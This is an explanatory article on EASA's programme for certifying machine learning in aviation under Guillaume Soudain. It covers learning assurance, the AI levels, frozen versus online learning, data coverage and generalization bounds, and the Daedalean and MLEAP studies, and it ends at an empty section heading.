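# Guillaume Soudain on the limits of certifiable machine learning in aviation

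## Who is Guillaume Soudain, and why is learned software hard to certify for aircraft?

Guillaume Soudain manages the artificial intelligence programme of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and their equipment. Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety requirements that apply to it. Soudain's programme has to work out what such a finding can mean for machine learning, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by a programmer. As of late 2026, EASA's first proposed rules cover only systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and the one learned system that EASA appears to have approved for an airliner only warns the pilots.

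Soudain came to the subject from software. Slides for a November 2020 symposium (EASA, 2020) give his title as "Software Senior Expert / AI Project Manager". A slide deck from spring 2024, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, lists him as AI programme manager, with project managers under him for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. He co-wrote two technical reports on neural networks that EASA produced with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021. He also belongs to WG-114, a working group on AI at EUROCAE, the European organisation that writes technical standards for aviation equipment.

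Little of Soudain's thinking is public in his own words. The record is mostly slides, plus one statement that a journalist reported from a conference in Toulouse and a paraphrase in a trade brief. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2024) introduces a video in which he and Rosemberg André da Silva of ANAC, the Brazilian regulator, discuss how the group's standard relates to rulemaking, but there is no transcript. EASA (2025) listed him for a talk on the status of the AI roadmap and a panel on AI tools inside aviation organisations at its AI Days conference in August 2025, but the agenda gives only titles. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) covers the 2026 conference and quotes the agency and an exhibitor, but not Soudain. So most of the positions below are EASA's, produced by his programme but not necessarily stated by him.

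### How engineers assure ordinary software

Most airborne software follows a standard called DO-178C, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. The process runs roughly like this:

1. Safety engineers work out what happens if a function fails, and from that they assign an assurance level, from A (a failure could be catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how much evidence the later steps must produce.
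2. Engineers write requirements, each a "shall" statement that somebody can check. For a landing warning, one might read: the software shall raise an alert within half a second when the predicted stopping distance exceeds the runway remaining.
3. Designers break each requirement into smaller ones, until a programmer can write code from them without having to guess.
4. Programmers write the code, and reviewers trace each piece of it back to a requirement. If code has no requirement behind it, someone has to justify it or take it out.
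5. Testers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code's structure the tests exercised. A branch that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

Tracing forward shows that the software contains everything the designers wanted, and tracing backward shows that it contains nothing else. Both arguments depend on someone having written down what the designers wanted before the code existed.

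### Where the chain breaks

*EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (Soudain, 2020) lists a runway detector from Daedalean first among the use cases on which EASA would try out its guidelines. Such a system locates the runway in images from a forward-facing camera. Engineers can write adequate top-level requirements for it, such as that it find the runway from a given distance, in daylight, with a given accuracy.

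The process fails at step 3 because nobody can break "find the runway" into statements about pixels. Runways differ in width, paint and surface, and the same runway looks different when it is wet, snowy or seen against a low sun. Engineers therefore skip this step and collect images on which people have marked the runway. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often millions of them, that turn an input into an output) until the outputs match the marks. No single weight can be traced to a requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, describe such functions as inferred from data, whereas conventional ones are hard-coded from requirements. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, calls the behaviour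 of learned systems "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements".

Testing also provides much weaker evidence for a neural network. The code that runs a network is short and general, mostly loops of multiplication and addition, so a handful of images will exercise nearly all of it, whether the network is good or hopeless. Full structural coverage is valuable evidence in ordinary software, where it is hard to achieve, but with a network it takes little effort and gives an assessor almost no information about what the network has learned.

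Machine learning most weakens the backward argument, that the software contains nothing unwanted. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an example from joint work by EASA and Daedalean, in which a network for detecting aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images had shown the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor pylon has a triangular shape much like a cone's. If a programmer had written the rule "triangle means helicopter", a reviewer could have found that line of code and deleted it, but a network has no such line. Explainability methods, which relate a model's outputs to features of its inputs, can reveal a fault like this, but they do not prove that no others remain.

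In its 2020 slides summarizing the first report with Daedalean, EASA describes traditional safety assessment as compatible with neural networks, "with some adaptations". An engineer can therefore still carry out step 1 and ask what happens if the runway detector is wrong. The difficulty lies in the steps that are supposed to show how often and in what way it will be wrong.

EASA replaces those steps with learning assurance, its term for evidence that a model was trained and verified so that it performs its intended function. EASA described the 2020 report as a first major step in defining it. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The joint report uses a W instead, which still begins with requirements and ends with their verification. The steps between are preparing the data, planning the training, training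 the model, checking the training, implementing the trained model, and checking the implemented model. The focus of the evidence shifts from the code to the data and the learning process, which is why so much of EASA's later guidance concerns datasets and performance on unseen cases.

### Soudain's list of challenges

Soudain lists seven "common challenges" in his 2024 slides, each in a single line without argument. This list is the closest he has come, under his own name, to stating the whole problem.

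Four of them follow from the broken chain. First, development assurance frameworks are not adapted to learning and inference (running a trained model). Second, it is difficult to keep a specification comprehensive when it is expressed through data and knowledge. In the runway case, marked images replace the missing low-level requirements, and nobody can review a large image collection as they would a page of "shall" statements. Third, developers have to deal with bias and variance: a model may be too simple to capture the pattern in its data, or may fit the accidents of one training set so closely that a different set would have produced a different model. Fourth, they have to find relevant guarantees about the model and about the absence of unintended behaviour, such as that in the traffic cone example.

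The fifth challenge is coping with limits in the predictability and explainability of the application's behaviour. This affects more people than the developer, since a pilot who gets an odd output has seconds to decide whether to believe it. The sixth is shared operational authority in new types of human-AI interaction. If a system and a pilot can both act, somebody has to decide in advance which one prevails, and better training data would not settle that. The last is adaptivity, EASA's word for a model that keeps changing in service. Developers can avoid this problem by fixing the parameters before approval, which is the approach regulators have taken so far.

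The slides also show seven concrete uses across aviation that Soudain had in mind when he drew up the list. Five are computer vision tasks, including guiding landings visually, detecting debris on runways and detecting damage in maintenance images. The other two are optimisation tasks in traffic management.

### The AI levels

EASA sorts applications by the role they leave to a human. The current definitions are in its 2026 conference paper, which also includes a Level 0 for automated information processing with no link to decisions.

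At Level 1, the system assists a person, who decides and acts. Examples are a runway overrun alert and the runway detector when it only advises the pilot.

At Level 2, the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically while a human oversees it. Soudain's slides divide the level into cooperation (2A), in which the system helps with a human's task, and collaboration (2B), in which the human and the system work together towards a shared goal. Boeing and EASA have investigated an AI-based auto-taxiing system. Such a system would fit Level 2 if a crew on board watched it and could take over.

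Level 3 is advanced automation, with limited or no human intervention in real time. An example would be a cargo drone that chose its own diversion airfield with no pilot following the flight. Soudain drew another box beyond this for autonomous AI, "Level 3C or 4", and put a question mark in it.

The levels do not specify a technique, so a small network could be at Level 3 and a very large one at Level 1. They also do not replace the assurance levels A to E, because a system that only advises pilots can still do serious harm if it is wrong and they rely on it. A statement that EASA "accepts Level 1" therefore does not specify which kind of model is accepted or how critical its function can be.

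### Which documents bind anyone

EASA has published a good deal on AI since 2020, and very little of it is law.

EASA (2020) issued the first roadmap, and Roadmap 2.0 followed in May 2023. Both set out what the agency plans to do and place no duty on manufacturers.

The concept papers are non-binding guidance and contain most of the technical substance. Issue 01, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, came out in 2021. Issue 02 added Level 2. Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, dates it to 6 March 2024 in the slide deck *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. According to Soudain, the 2023 consultation on Issue 02 drew 900 comments from 34 stakeholders, about half of them from industry. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error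 towards a reward), symbolic AI and Level 3, and is the last concept paper planned in Roadmap 2.0. The agency still called it a proposed issue in September.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage than the guidance. EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to fit aviation rules to the EU's AI Act, and its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. EASA published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at Levels 1 and 2. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, reported a three-month comment period and a second proposal, due in 2026, to apply the general framework to each aviation domain. Comments actually closed in March 2026. Ryan found that, as of 10 September, EASA had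 yet to respond to them or issue the second proposal. NPA 2025-07 also has no counterpart to the new material in Proposed Issue 03 of the guidance.

An applicant with a product ready today needs a special condition, a requirement that a regulator writes for a particular design when existing standards do not cover a novel feature. By the time of Roadmap 2.0, EASA was already using special conditions to apply its concept papers in certification projects, which can make otherwise non-binding guidance binding on a single manufacturer.

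WG-114 and its American counterpart, SAE's G-34 committee, have been writing an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) presents a session on tracing the standard to the EASA concept paper. Because Soudain is a member of WG-114, the regulator helps write the standard that manufacturers would use to meet its requirements.

### The 2025 forecast and what came of it

On 17 October 2024, Soudain told a conference in Toulouse that EASA had set a framework enabling the certification of a Level 1 system in 2025, as Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. Read strictly, this means that the framework allowed for certification in 2025, not that any product would be certified by then, though the headline is worded as a forecast.

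The obvious candidate was Daedalean's traffic detection, which uses cameras to spot other aircraft. In June, AIN (2025) reported that the American and European regulators had completed two of four audits, and that the company was aiming for assurance level C and expected certification by the end of the year. In October, AOPA, the American pilots' association, still described the fixed-wing version, PilotEye, as going through certification. According to a background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Soudain said that an AI-based traffic detection system might get its certificate early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. It is unclear whether it did.

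A different product, Embraer's Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS), seems to have been approved first. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois had named runway overrun alerting as the likely first application, ahead of traffic detection. On 29 December 2025 ANAC announced a special condition for ROAAS, a Level 1 system that uses small "frozen" neural networks, whose parameters no longer change. EASA approved ROAAS for the E-Jet E2 airliner family in July 2026, Donald (2026) reported in *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA*.

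The two announcements probably describe the same product, though this is an inference. The maker, the system's name and the order of approvals, Brazil and then Europe, all fit. But ANAC did not name the aircraft, and neither Donald, who wrote of "predictive algorithms", nor Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026) mentions AI. If the product is the same, EASA approved its first Level 1 system for an airliner about half a year after the date in Soudain's statement.

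It is also a much easier case than the runway detector, because nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation, the system works from speed, mass, flap setting, braking capability and runway condition, and the crew decides whether to go around or brake harder. These inputs are a few measured quantities governed by known physics. ANAC says the networks are used because they calculate quickly and accurately with little memory and processing. This suggests that they replace a computation engineers could already do by other means, and that engineers could therefore check the networks' results against it.

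## Why must a model be frozen before approval, and why did supervised learning come first?

The neural networks in Embraer's runway overrun system are frozen, and since 2021 EASA's guidance has assumed that every learned system is. An approval rests on tests of one set of weights, and those weights soon change if the model keeps learning. EASA began with supervised learning because its training examples include the correct answers, so an assessor can count how often the model is wrong.

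These two limits are separate, though people often confuse them. The first concerns when a model learns, before approval or in service, and the second concerns how it learns: from labelled examples (supervised), from unlabelled data (unsupervised), or by trial and error towards a reward (reinforcement learning). Any combination is possible. A runway detector trained on labelled images could keep adjusting itself in service, which would make it supervised and online. Engineers could also train a drone's controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and freeze its weights before the first flight.

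The word "online" adds to the confusion. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a 2024 NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues, defines online learning as training in small increments on examples that reach the algorithm one after another. A developer can train a model this way in a laboratory and then stop, which produces a frozen model, or "static" in the report's terms. EASA's exclusion applies to learning that continues after approval.

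### How far each limit has moved

EASA has hardly changed its limit on when a model may learn. Issue 01 of the concept paper, EASA's first guidance from 2021, covers offline learning "where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval" and leaves out "adaptive or online learning processes". Issue 02, EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, repeats the limit in 2024 but drops the word "adaptive", perhaps because it also uses "adaptivity" for a quality EASA wants in systems that work alongside people. Both issues name Soudain as author, but they are agency guidance approved by EASA's chief engineer, not personal statements.

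Discussing NPA 2025-07, the first proposed rules, EASA told a trade magazine that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments", according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA qualified this with "at this stage", so the ban is provisional. It did not mention online learning when it announced Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, or include it among the emerging technologies it named for its September 2026 conference. The proposed rules still exclude online learning, and neither text points to a change.

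The range of methods covered has widened twice. Issue 01 covered only supervised learning. Issue 02 added a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for the next update. Proposed Issue 03 added reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program draws inferences from an explicit store of logic and knowledge. Applicants had some part in that last step. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), aviation's high safety standards were pushing some of them towards knowledge-based methods.

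Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* lists supervised and unsupervised learning as covered by the proposed rules, with reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems to follow. A manufacturer with a controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore has draft guidance to work from in late 2026, but no proposed rule.

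### Why an approval needs a fixed model

The concept papers list the exclusion in one line among their scope limits, and Soudain names adaptivity as a challenge in his slides without elaborating. Readers have to infer the argument for the exclusion from how certification works.

An applicant submits a particular configuration: the weights, the code that runs them, the steps that prepare the camera image, and the hardware. Updating the model in service changes the weights and skips every step that follows training in the W-shaped process, so the evidence on file no longer describes the model on the aircraft.

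When engineers change conventional software, they can often trace which requirements the changed code implements, retest those, and argue that the rest of the program behaves as before. This is rarely possible with neural networks, because they process different inputs with largely the same weights. Adjusting the weights to improve the output for one image can change the output for many others.

Suppose a runway detector finds the runway on 99 of 100 test approaches to an old airport with dark asphalt and bright paint. An airline then opens a route to a new airport with pale concrete, where the detector finds it on only 90 of 100. After each landing the runway's position is known, so the system labels its own images and adjusts its weights. Two months later it finds the runway on 98 of 100 approaches to the new airport, but on only 93 of 100 to the old one. It now relies less on the contrast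 between dark surface and bright paint, and because the aircraft has not returned to the old airport, no images from there have counteracted that change. The figures are invented, but the effect is well known, and researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

The crew would have watched the detector improve week by week, and would get no warning of the loss before discovering it on their first approach back to the old airport. Other aircraft in the fleet, flying other routes, would by then have different weights, so engineers who found a fault in one could not assume that the others shared it. After an accident, investigators would need the exact weights in use at the time.

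Freezing has a drawback here too, because the frozen detector would have stayed at 90 at the new airport. The airline would have to accept that or keep the new airport outside the detector's operational design domain (the declared range of conditions in which the model is meant to work) until the developer supplied a better version.

### Why labelled answers came first

An ordinary software test needs an input and an expected result, and labelled data supply both. An assessor can run the model on labelled images that the developer kept out of training, measure how far its output differs from the labels, and compare the result with the requirement. The labels may be wrong, and the images may leave out conditions that matter, but everyone agrees on what counts as an error.

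Unsupervised learning has no expected result to compare the model's output with, so the only measure during training is whether the model has settled into a stable solution. An algorithm that sorts engine vibration records into groups, for example, may settle on groups that reflect which workshop fitted the sensor, and it takes an expert to notice that this stable solution is useless.

EASA's limits on criticality reflect this difference. In Issue 02 the agency said it would initially accept supervised models only below assurance levels A and B, and unsupervised ones only at level D, where a failure has minor effects. It explained that some ways of meeting the objectives, such as generalisation bounds, were even less mature for unsupervised learning. These bounds limit how much worse a model can do on unseen data than on development data.

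Reinforcement learning is even harder to assure, because the model's own actions affect which situations it faces next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts an existing method for building safety arguments about supervised models. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. The assessor has to judge whole sequences of actions, because a single left turn may be harmless or may be the start of a collision.

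The developer also has to express everything the vehicle should do as a reward. A shortcut through an unsafe zone reaches the goal sooner, so the developer must discourage it. One way is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Another is to count violations separately and train the model to keep their expected total below a threshold. This limits only the average across missions, so a single mission can still exceed the threshold. The vehicle in the example may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but a limit of 20 on the average would permit nine missions with no violations and a tenth with 200 steps.

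The simulator supplies most of the training data. Imrie and colleagues point out that it must reproduce real dynamics, cover the operating environment, and generate sensor inputs that match those of the deployed system. Instead of fixed datasets, their method produces a training plan, an internal test plan, and a verification plan that an independent team draws up. The training plan must return the model to important situations often enough. For an aircraft controller, the verification plan would have to cover gusts, wet runways, failed sensors and combinations of these. If the simulator cannot produce a certain pattern of gusts, running more simulated landings will not train or test the model on that pattern.

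*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that if a simulator falls below the fidelity that its declared use needs, the evaluation itself fails, and an assessor cannot treat the result as slightly inaccurate. If the simulator is itself learned from data, the paper argues that its fidelity should be certified for the actions that the model under test actually selects. This is difficult when a model is trained by trial and error, because it may well settle on actions that no engineer thought to check in the simulator.

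The delivery vehicle shows what an assurance argument for reinforcement learning would contain. It does not show that such an argument could meet aviation's standards, because the developers only required the vehicle to reach its goal on at least 60% of missions.

### What freezing leaves unsolved

A frozen model can still fall below its requirement when conditions change, for example when an airport repaints its markings or installs new lights, or when a camera lens ages. This is called drift.

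EASA's answer is to monitor the system in service, retrain it on the ground, and introduce the new version through what it described to Halldale as "controlled and documented change processes". It expects organisations to define measurable performance indicators and keep traceable records. Agogino and colleagues describe a similar cycle in which, after a set period or number of operations, the developer retrains on data from service and replaces one static model with another.

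Retraining on the ground can cause the same forgetting as in the runway example, but the developer can run the old airport's test images before release, see the drop from 99 to 93, and fix it. Freezing is valuable mostly because it ensures that a change is tested before the next flight.

Monitoring is the weaker part of the answer because it works only if someone can find out what the right output was. That is easy for a runway detector, since the landing shows where the runway was. But if a traffic detector misses an aircraft that the pilots and air traffic control also miss, there may be no record that anything went wrong. Renewed approval also takes time, and if the wait is long, operators have a reason to put off retraining and keep flying an outdated model.

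Freezing a model also does not mean that engineers understand it. If they had frozen the network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, they would only have made the mistake repeatable. A frozen model is still too large to test exhaustively, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite test set can certify correctness over a large input space. Fixed weights do, however, allow mathematical proof. The same paper describes how researchers used a solver called Reluplex to prove ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Such a proof holds for one set of weights, so researchers would have to run it again after an update.

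EASA does not consider freezing a model sufficient. Its framework has separate requirements for explainability, and it adds safety risk mitigation for models that remain too much of a "black box". The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter. It told Halldale that systems whose processing and decisions people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for use on board, which would rule out many frozen networks as well.

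### Approving changes in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction as EASA in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. It calls a model that developers fix before use "learned" AI and one that changes in use "learning" AI. These names are clearer than "offline" and "online" because they describe the product without implying how the developer trained it. The NASA report by Agogino and colleagues, written partly to inform the FAA, covers only learned AI and supervised training, so American work has started with much the same scope as EASA's.

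American medical-device regulation has gone further. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

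Such a plan would suit the runway detector. The developer could commit to retraining on images from new airports, keeping the network's structure unchanged, and releasing a new version only if it performed at least as well as the previous one at every airport in a fixed test set. The regulator would approve this procedure once instead of each version, and aircraft would still carry a frozen model between releases. This seems compatible with EASA's demand for controlled change, although EASA did not mention approval in advance in its statement to Halldale.

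### What online learning would need

For online learning, the applicant would need to show that no experience within the operational design domain could lead the model's update rule to produce a model that fails the safety requirements. This claim would cover every model the system might become, and with learning assurance it is already difficult to support such a claim for a single model.

Short of that, an applicant could try to confine the changes. It would first have to show that the system learns from correct data, since a misaligned camera could train the detector to place runways slightly too far left. The aircraft would also need to carry a fixed set of test images, including some from the old airport, and revert to the last approved weights if an update did worse on them. Conventional software would have to limit the effects of bad outputs in the meantime. Investigators would need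 a log of every version, and pilots would need a way to know when the system no longer behaves as it did when they trained on it.

Some of this evidence could come from ordinary flights. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of Proposed Issue 03, mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. A self-updating copy of the detector could run this way beside the frozen one, sending its outputs only to a recorder, and the developer could see over a year of flights whether the copy forgets.

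An aircraft that tests each update before using it would in effect carry a series of frozen models, with a computer program approving each one. EASA would then have to decide whether to let a program make a finding that has so far been the regulator's responsibility.

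## What must be shown about the data and about performance on unseen cases?

An applicant must show that its data match and cover the conditions in which the model will work, and that the measured performance will carry over to unseen inputs. A few thousand successful tests can support a claim that a model fails less than once in a thousand cases. But testing alone cannot support the lower failure rates that aviation requires for its most critical functions, and EASA's initial limits exclude learned components from those functions.

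The evidence is built up through the W-shaped process, which EASA turned into numbered objectives in its concept papers. The details below come from Issue 02, which is agency guidance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that the proposed Issue 03 renumbers the objectives.

### From requirements to the aircraft computer

The applicant starts by defining the requirements and the operational design domain. For the runway detector, the whole system's domain might be hard-surface runways in daylight and clear weather. The learned component needs a more detailed domain, with ranges for image brightness, contrast, and blur from camera vibration. EASA expects specialists to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other. The applicant also sets requirements for the data, such as their accuracy, origin and labeling. The applicant then checks everything that follows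 against this reviewed specification.

In data management, developers collect, label and clean the images and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare candidate models, and the test set only after they have a trained model. For safety-related applications, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. This requirement may be too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are separate data points but almost the same picture. Reserving whole landing approaches, or whole airports, for the test set would be safer. The evidence from data management is a set of data that an assessor can trace back to its sources.

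Before training, the applicant documents the network's structure and the error measure that training will minimise, confirms that the system cannot learn in service, and proposes a bound on how much performance may drop on unseen data. Training then produces error curves, validation results and evidence that repeating it gives a similar model.

The applicant uses the test set to verify the trained model. It measures performance, then checks stability (whether small disturbances such as sensor noise change the output) and robustness in adverse conditions such as fog and snow. It also tries inputs from outside the domain and inputs designed to cause errors. If developers use the results to improve the model, the test set may no longer count as unseen, and they may have to collect another.

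To implement the model on the aircraft computer, engineers convert it to a different format and may store its weights with fewer digits to save memory. These changes can push a detection score from just above a threshold to just below it. Graphics processors add another difficulty because existing guidance on airborne hardware does not account for some of their features, including timing that is hard to predict.

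Engineers run the test set again on the aircraft computer, compare the outputs with those of the trained model, and check running time and memory use. The applicant then reviews the data and the verification work to confirm that both were complete. The last step, verifying the requirements of the whole system, follows conventional practice.

### Checking the data

Data are representative if they follow the distribution met in operation, and complete if they cover the whole operational design domain. These aims can conflict, and EASA (2024), in slides for a session that Soudain introduced, called balancing them "a delicate task". If one approach in a thousand takes place in snow, a representative set of 100,000 images contains about 100 with snow, perhaps too few to test the detector properly. Adding 5,000 more images with snow would make the set more complete but less representative, so the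 developer would have to correct for the excess when estimating the overall failure rate.

EASA suggests checking representativeness with standard statistical tests that compare the distribution of a parameter, such as altitude or time of day, with the expected one. To check completeness, it suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into a grid of boxes, and counting the data points in each box to find any that are empty.

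The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes, and ten parameters give 10 billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls the evidence of completeness that EASA expects "a significant engineering hurdle" for this reason. One alternative is to cover pairs of parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, each with 100 combinations of intervals, for a total of 4,500. EASA asks for this pairwise coverage when the applicant evaluates performance, but it still wants the whole domain covered for stability. A pairwise check could miss a fault that appears only when a wet runway, a low sun and pale concrete occur together.

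In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), developers first define the target distribution of each parameter and compare their simulated data with it to find mismatches and thinly covered regions. They then assess completeness. This method suits collision avoidance because a few quantities, such as distance, speed and heading, describe an encounter.

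Images are harder because no list of parameters describes them fully. EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. For example, the developers of the network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter could have covered every combination of weather, distance and light without having a parameter for triangular objects on the ground. EASA mentions statistical tools that test whether whole images resemble the expected data, but these tools also have error rates, which the applicant must establish.

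Other researchers derive the domain from recorded data. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) describes a tool, autoSAFE, whose result does not depend on the order in which it processes records. The paper presents this as a possible contribution to an assurance case and does not claim compliance with EASA's objectives. A domain built this way will fit the data well but may leave out conditions that nobody recorded, so the expert review would still be necessary.

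### What a test result can support

The generalization gap is the difference between a model's error on the data used in development and its expected error in operation. EASA's November 2020 slides describe a guarantee about generalization as "crucial" to learning assurance. That statement is in the part under the name of Xavier Henriquel, a safety assessment expert at the agency. Soudain's name appears before the slides on the W-shaped process.

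How tight a guarantee can be depends on whether the model was already fixed when the test data came in. Suppose it was, and engineers run n independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits the chance that the measured and true error rates differ by more than e:

chance ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

Engineers need about 18,400 tests to know the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The formula does not include the size of the network, so a network with a thousand weights needs as many tests as one with a billion.

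When a model makes no errors in testing, a simpler calculation supports a stronger claim. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Zero failures in about 3,000 tests therefore support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. With one failure, the engineers would need about 4,700 tests to make the same claim.

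The required number of tests rises in proportion to the reliability claimed. Showing a failure rate below 1 in a billion, roughly what regulators expect per flight hour for catastrophic failures of large airliners, takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. If each test were an hour of flight, a thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years. A camera collects images much faster, but thousands of frames from one approach amount to far fewer independent tests.

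The training data support a much weaker conclusion, because the training algorithm selected the model for its performance on them. A bound must therefore hold for every model the algorithm could have selected. This bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of points that a class of models can sort into two groups in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can separate the three corners of a triangle into any two groups, but no arrangement of four points allows this. For common neural networks, d grows at least in proportion to the number of weights.

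EASA gives one version of the bound in Issue 02, where n is now the number of training examples and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails:

gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

For large networks the last term hardly matters, and the result depends on the ratio d/n. With d = 1 million, n = 10 million and 95% confidence, the gap could be as large as 0.55. Other standard versions of the bound give slightly more than 0.6. The guarantee is worthless at this size, because a network with no training errors could still be wrong more than half the time. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion examples.

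EASA accepts the first Daedalean report's conclusion that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks. Until sharper ones exist, it allows applicants to use bounds from the test phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set. Freezing a model helps here too, because the simpler formula applies only to a model chosen without using the test data. If developers compare 100 finished models on the same test set and keep the best, they need about 41,500 tests instead of 18,400 for the same precision. If they keep adjusting the model after seeing the results, even that increase is not enough.

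All of these calculations assume that the test cases are drawn independently from the conditions met in operation. Three thousand perfect approaches to airports with dark asphalt are little evidence that a system will work at a new airport with pale concrete. Much of the statistical argument therefore depends on the data checks, which rely more on expert judgement than the formulas do. EASA also wants margins on performance requirements to allow for the generalization gap, and it acknowledges that connecting probabilities from machine learning with those in safety analysis is challenging.

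### The two studies with Daedalean

The first joint study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used Daedalean's visual landing system, a fuller form of the runway detector. The system was designed for small aircraft in daylight and calculated how far the aircraft was from the correct glide path, much as a radio landing system does. It also attached an uncertainty estimate and a validity flag to each output. The study set out the W-shaped process, examined generalization, and worked out how a neural network could be included in a safety assessment. Aviation Today (2021) described the result as a baseline understanding that neural networks in safety-critical avionics were technically feasible.

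The second study, from July 2020 to May 2021, turned to traffic detection and to the steps that the first had treated lightly. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) is the updated version of a report that Soudain co-wrote. It calls for performance guarantees to hold when the network is moved from the development computer to the one on the aircraft, and describes this as a fundamental requirement. The study also examined how to detect unfamiliar inputs while the system runs, and how to combine the network with a tracker, which follows an object from one frame to the next. A tracker can keep following an aircraft that the network misses in a single frame, so the error rate per image may differ greatly from the rate at which the whole system loses an aircraft.

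Cima and colleagues concluded that the two projects had together investigated every step of the W, but they stated in a disclaimer that the report should not create any expectation of future certification. The studies showed what kind of evidence an applicant would need but did not settle which methods would produce it.

### MLEAP and the search for methods

Developers still complain about the lack of guidance. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) observes that EASA specifies properties of the operational design domain but gives no guidance on the format or method for defining it. An applicant can spend a year building a dataset without knowing whether the assessor will accept its way of showing completeness.

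EASA had commissioned a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find such methods. It ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with €1.475 million of EU funding. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the research, which covered data quality, generalization and robustness. EASA lists Soudain as its lead for the third task, on the robustness and stability of models. The findings are the consortium's and do not represent EASA's position.

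The researchers first tried methods on simple public datasets, such as handwritten digits, and then on three aviation problems. One was transcribing air traffic control instructions with at most 10% of words wrong, despite noise and French or Chinese accents. Another was finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third was replacing the large lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the drone collision avoidance system, with neural networks.

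In *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a subset of these factors. All the methods remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis, and those for speech recordings gave no useful results. The team still found the work encouraging and dismissed few methods. They recommended using the operational design domain to plan data collection, then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in the data.

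Galibert and colleagues warned that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with performance on unseen data. A developer who trusted such a measure could choose the worse of two models.

These findings partly answer the complaint about missing methods, because EASA could hardly have prescribed a method when a two-year project had found none that worked alone. But applicants still face the uncertainty, and in the 2026 studies described above, researchers are still working out how to demonstrate coverage. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA called the three MLEAP topics "central to making AI assurance practicable". It suggested that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but it did not name a technique for showing this.

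### Proofs, monitors and backup systems

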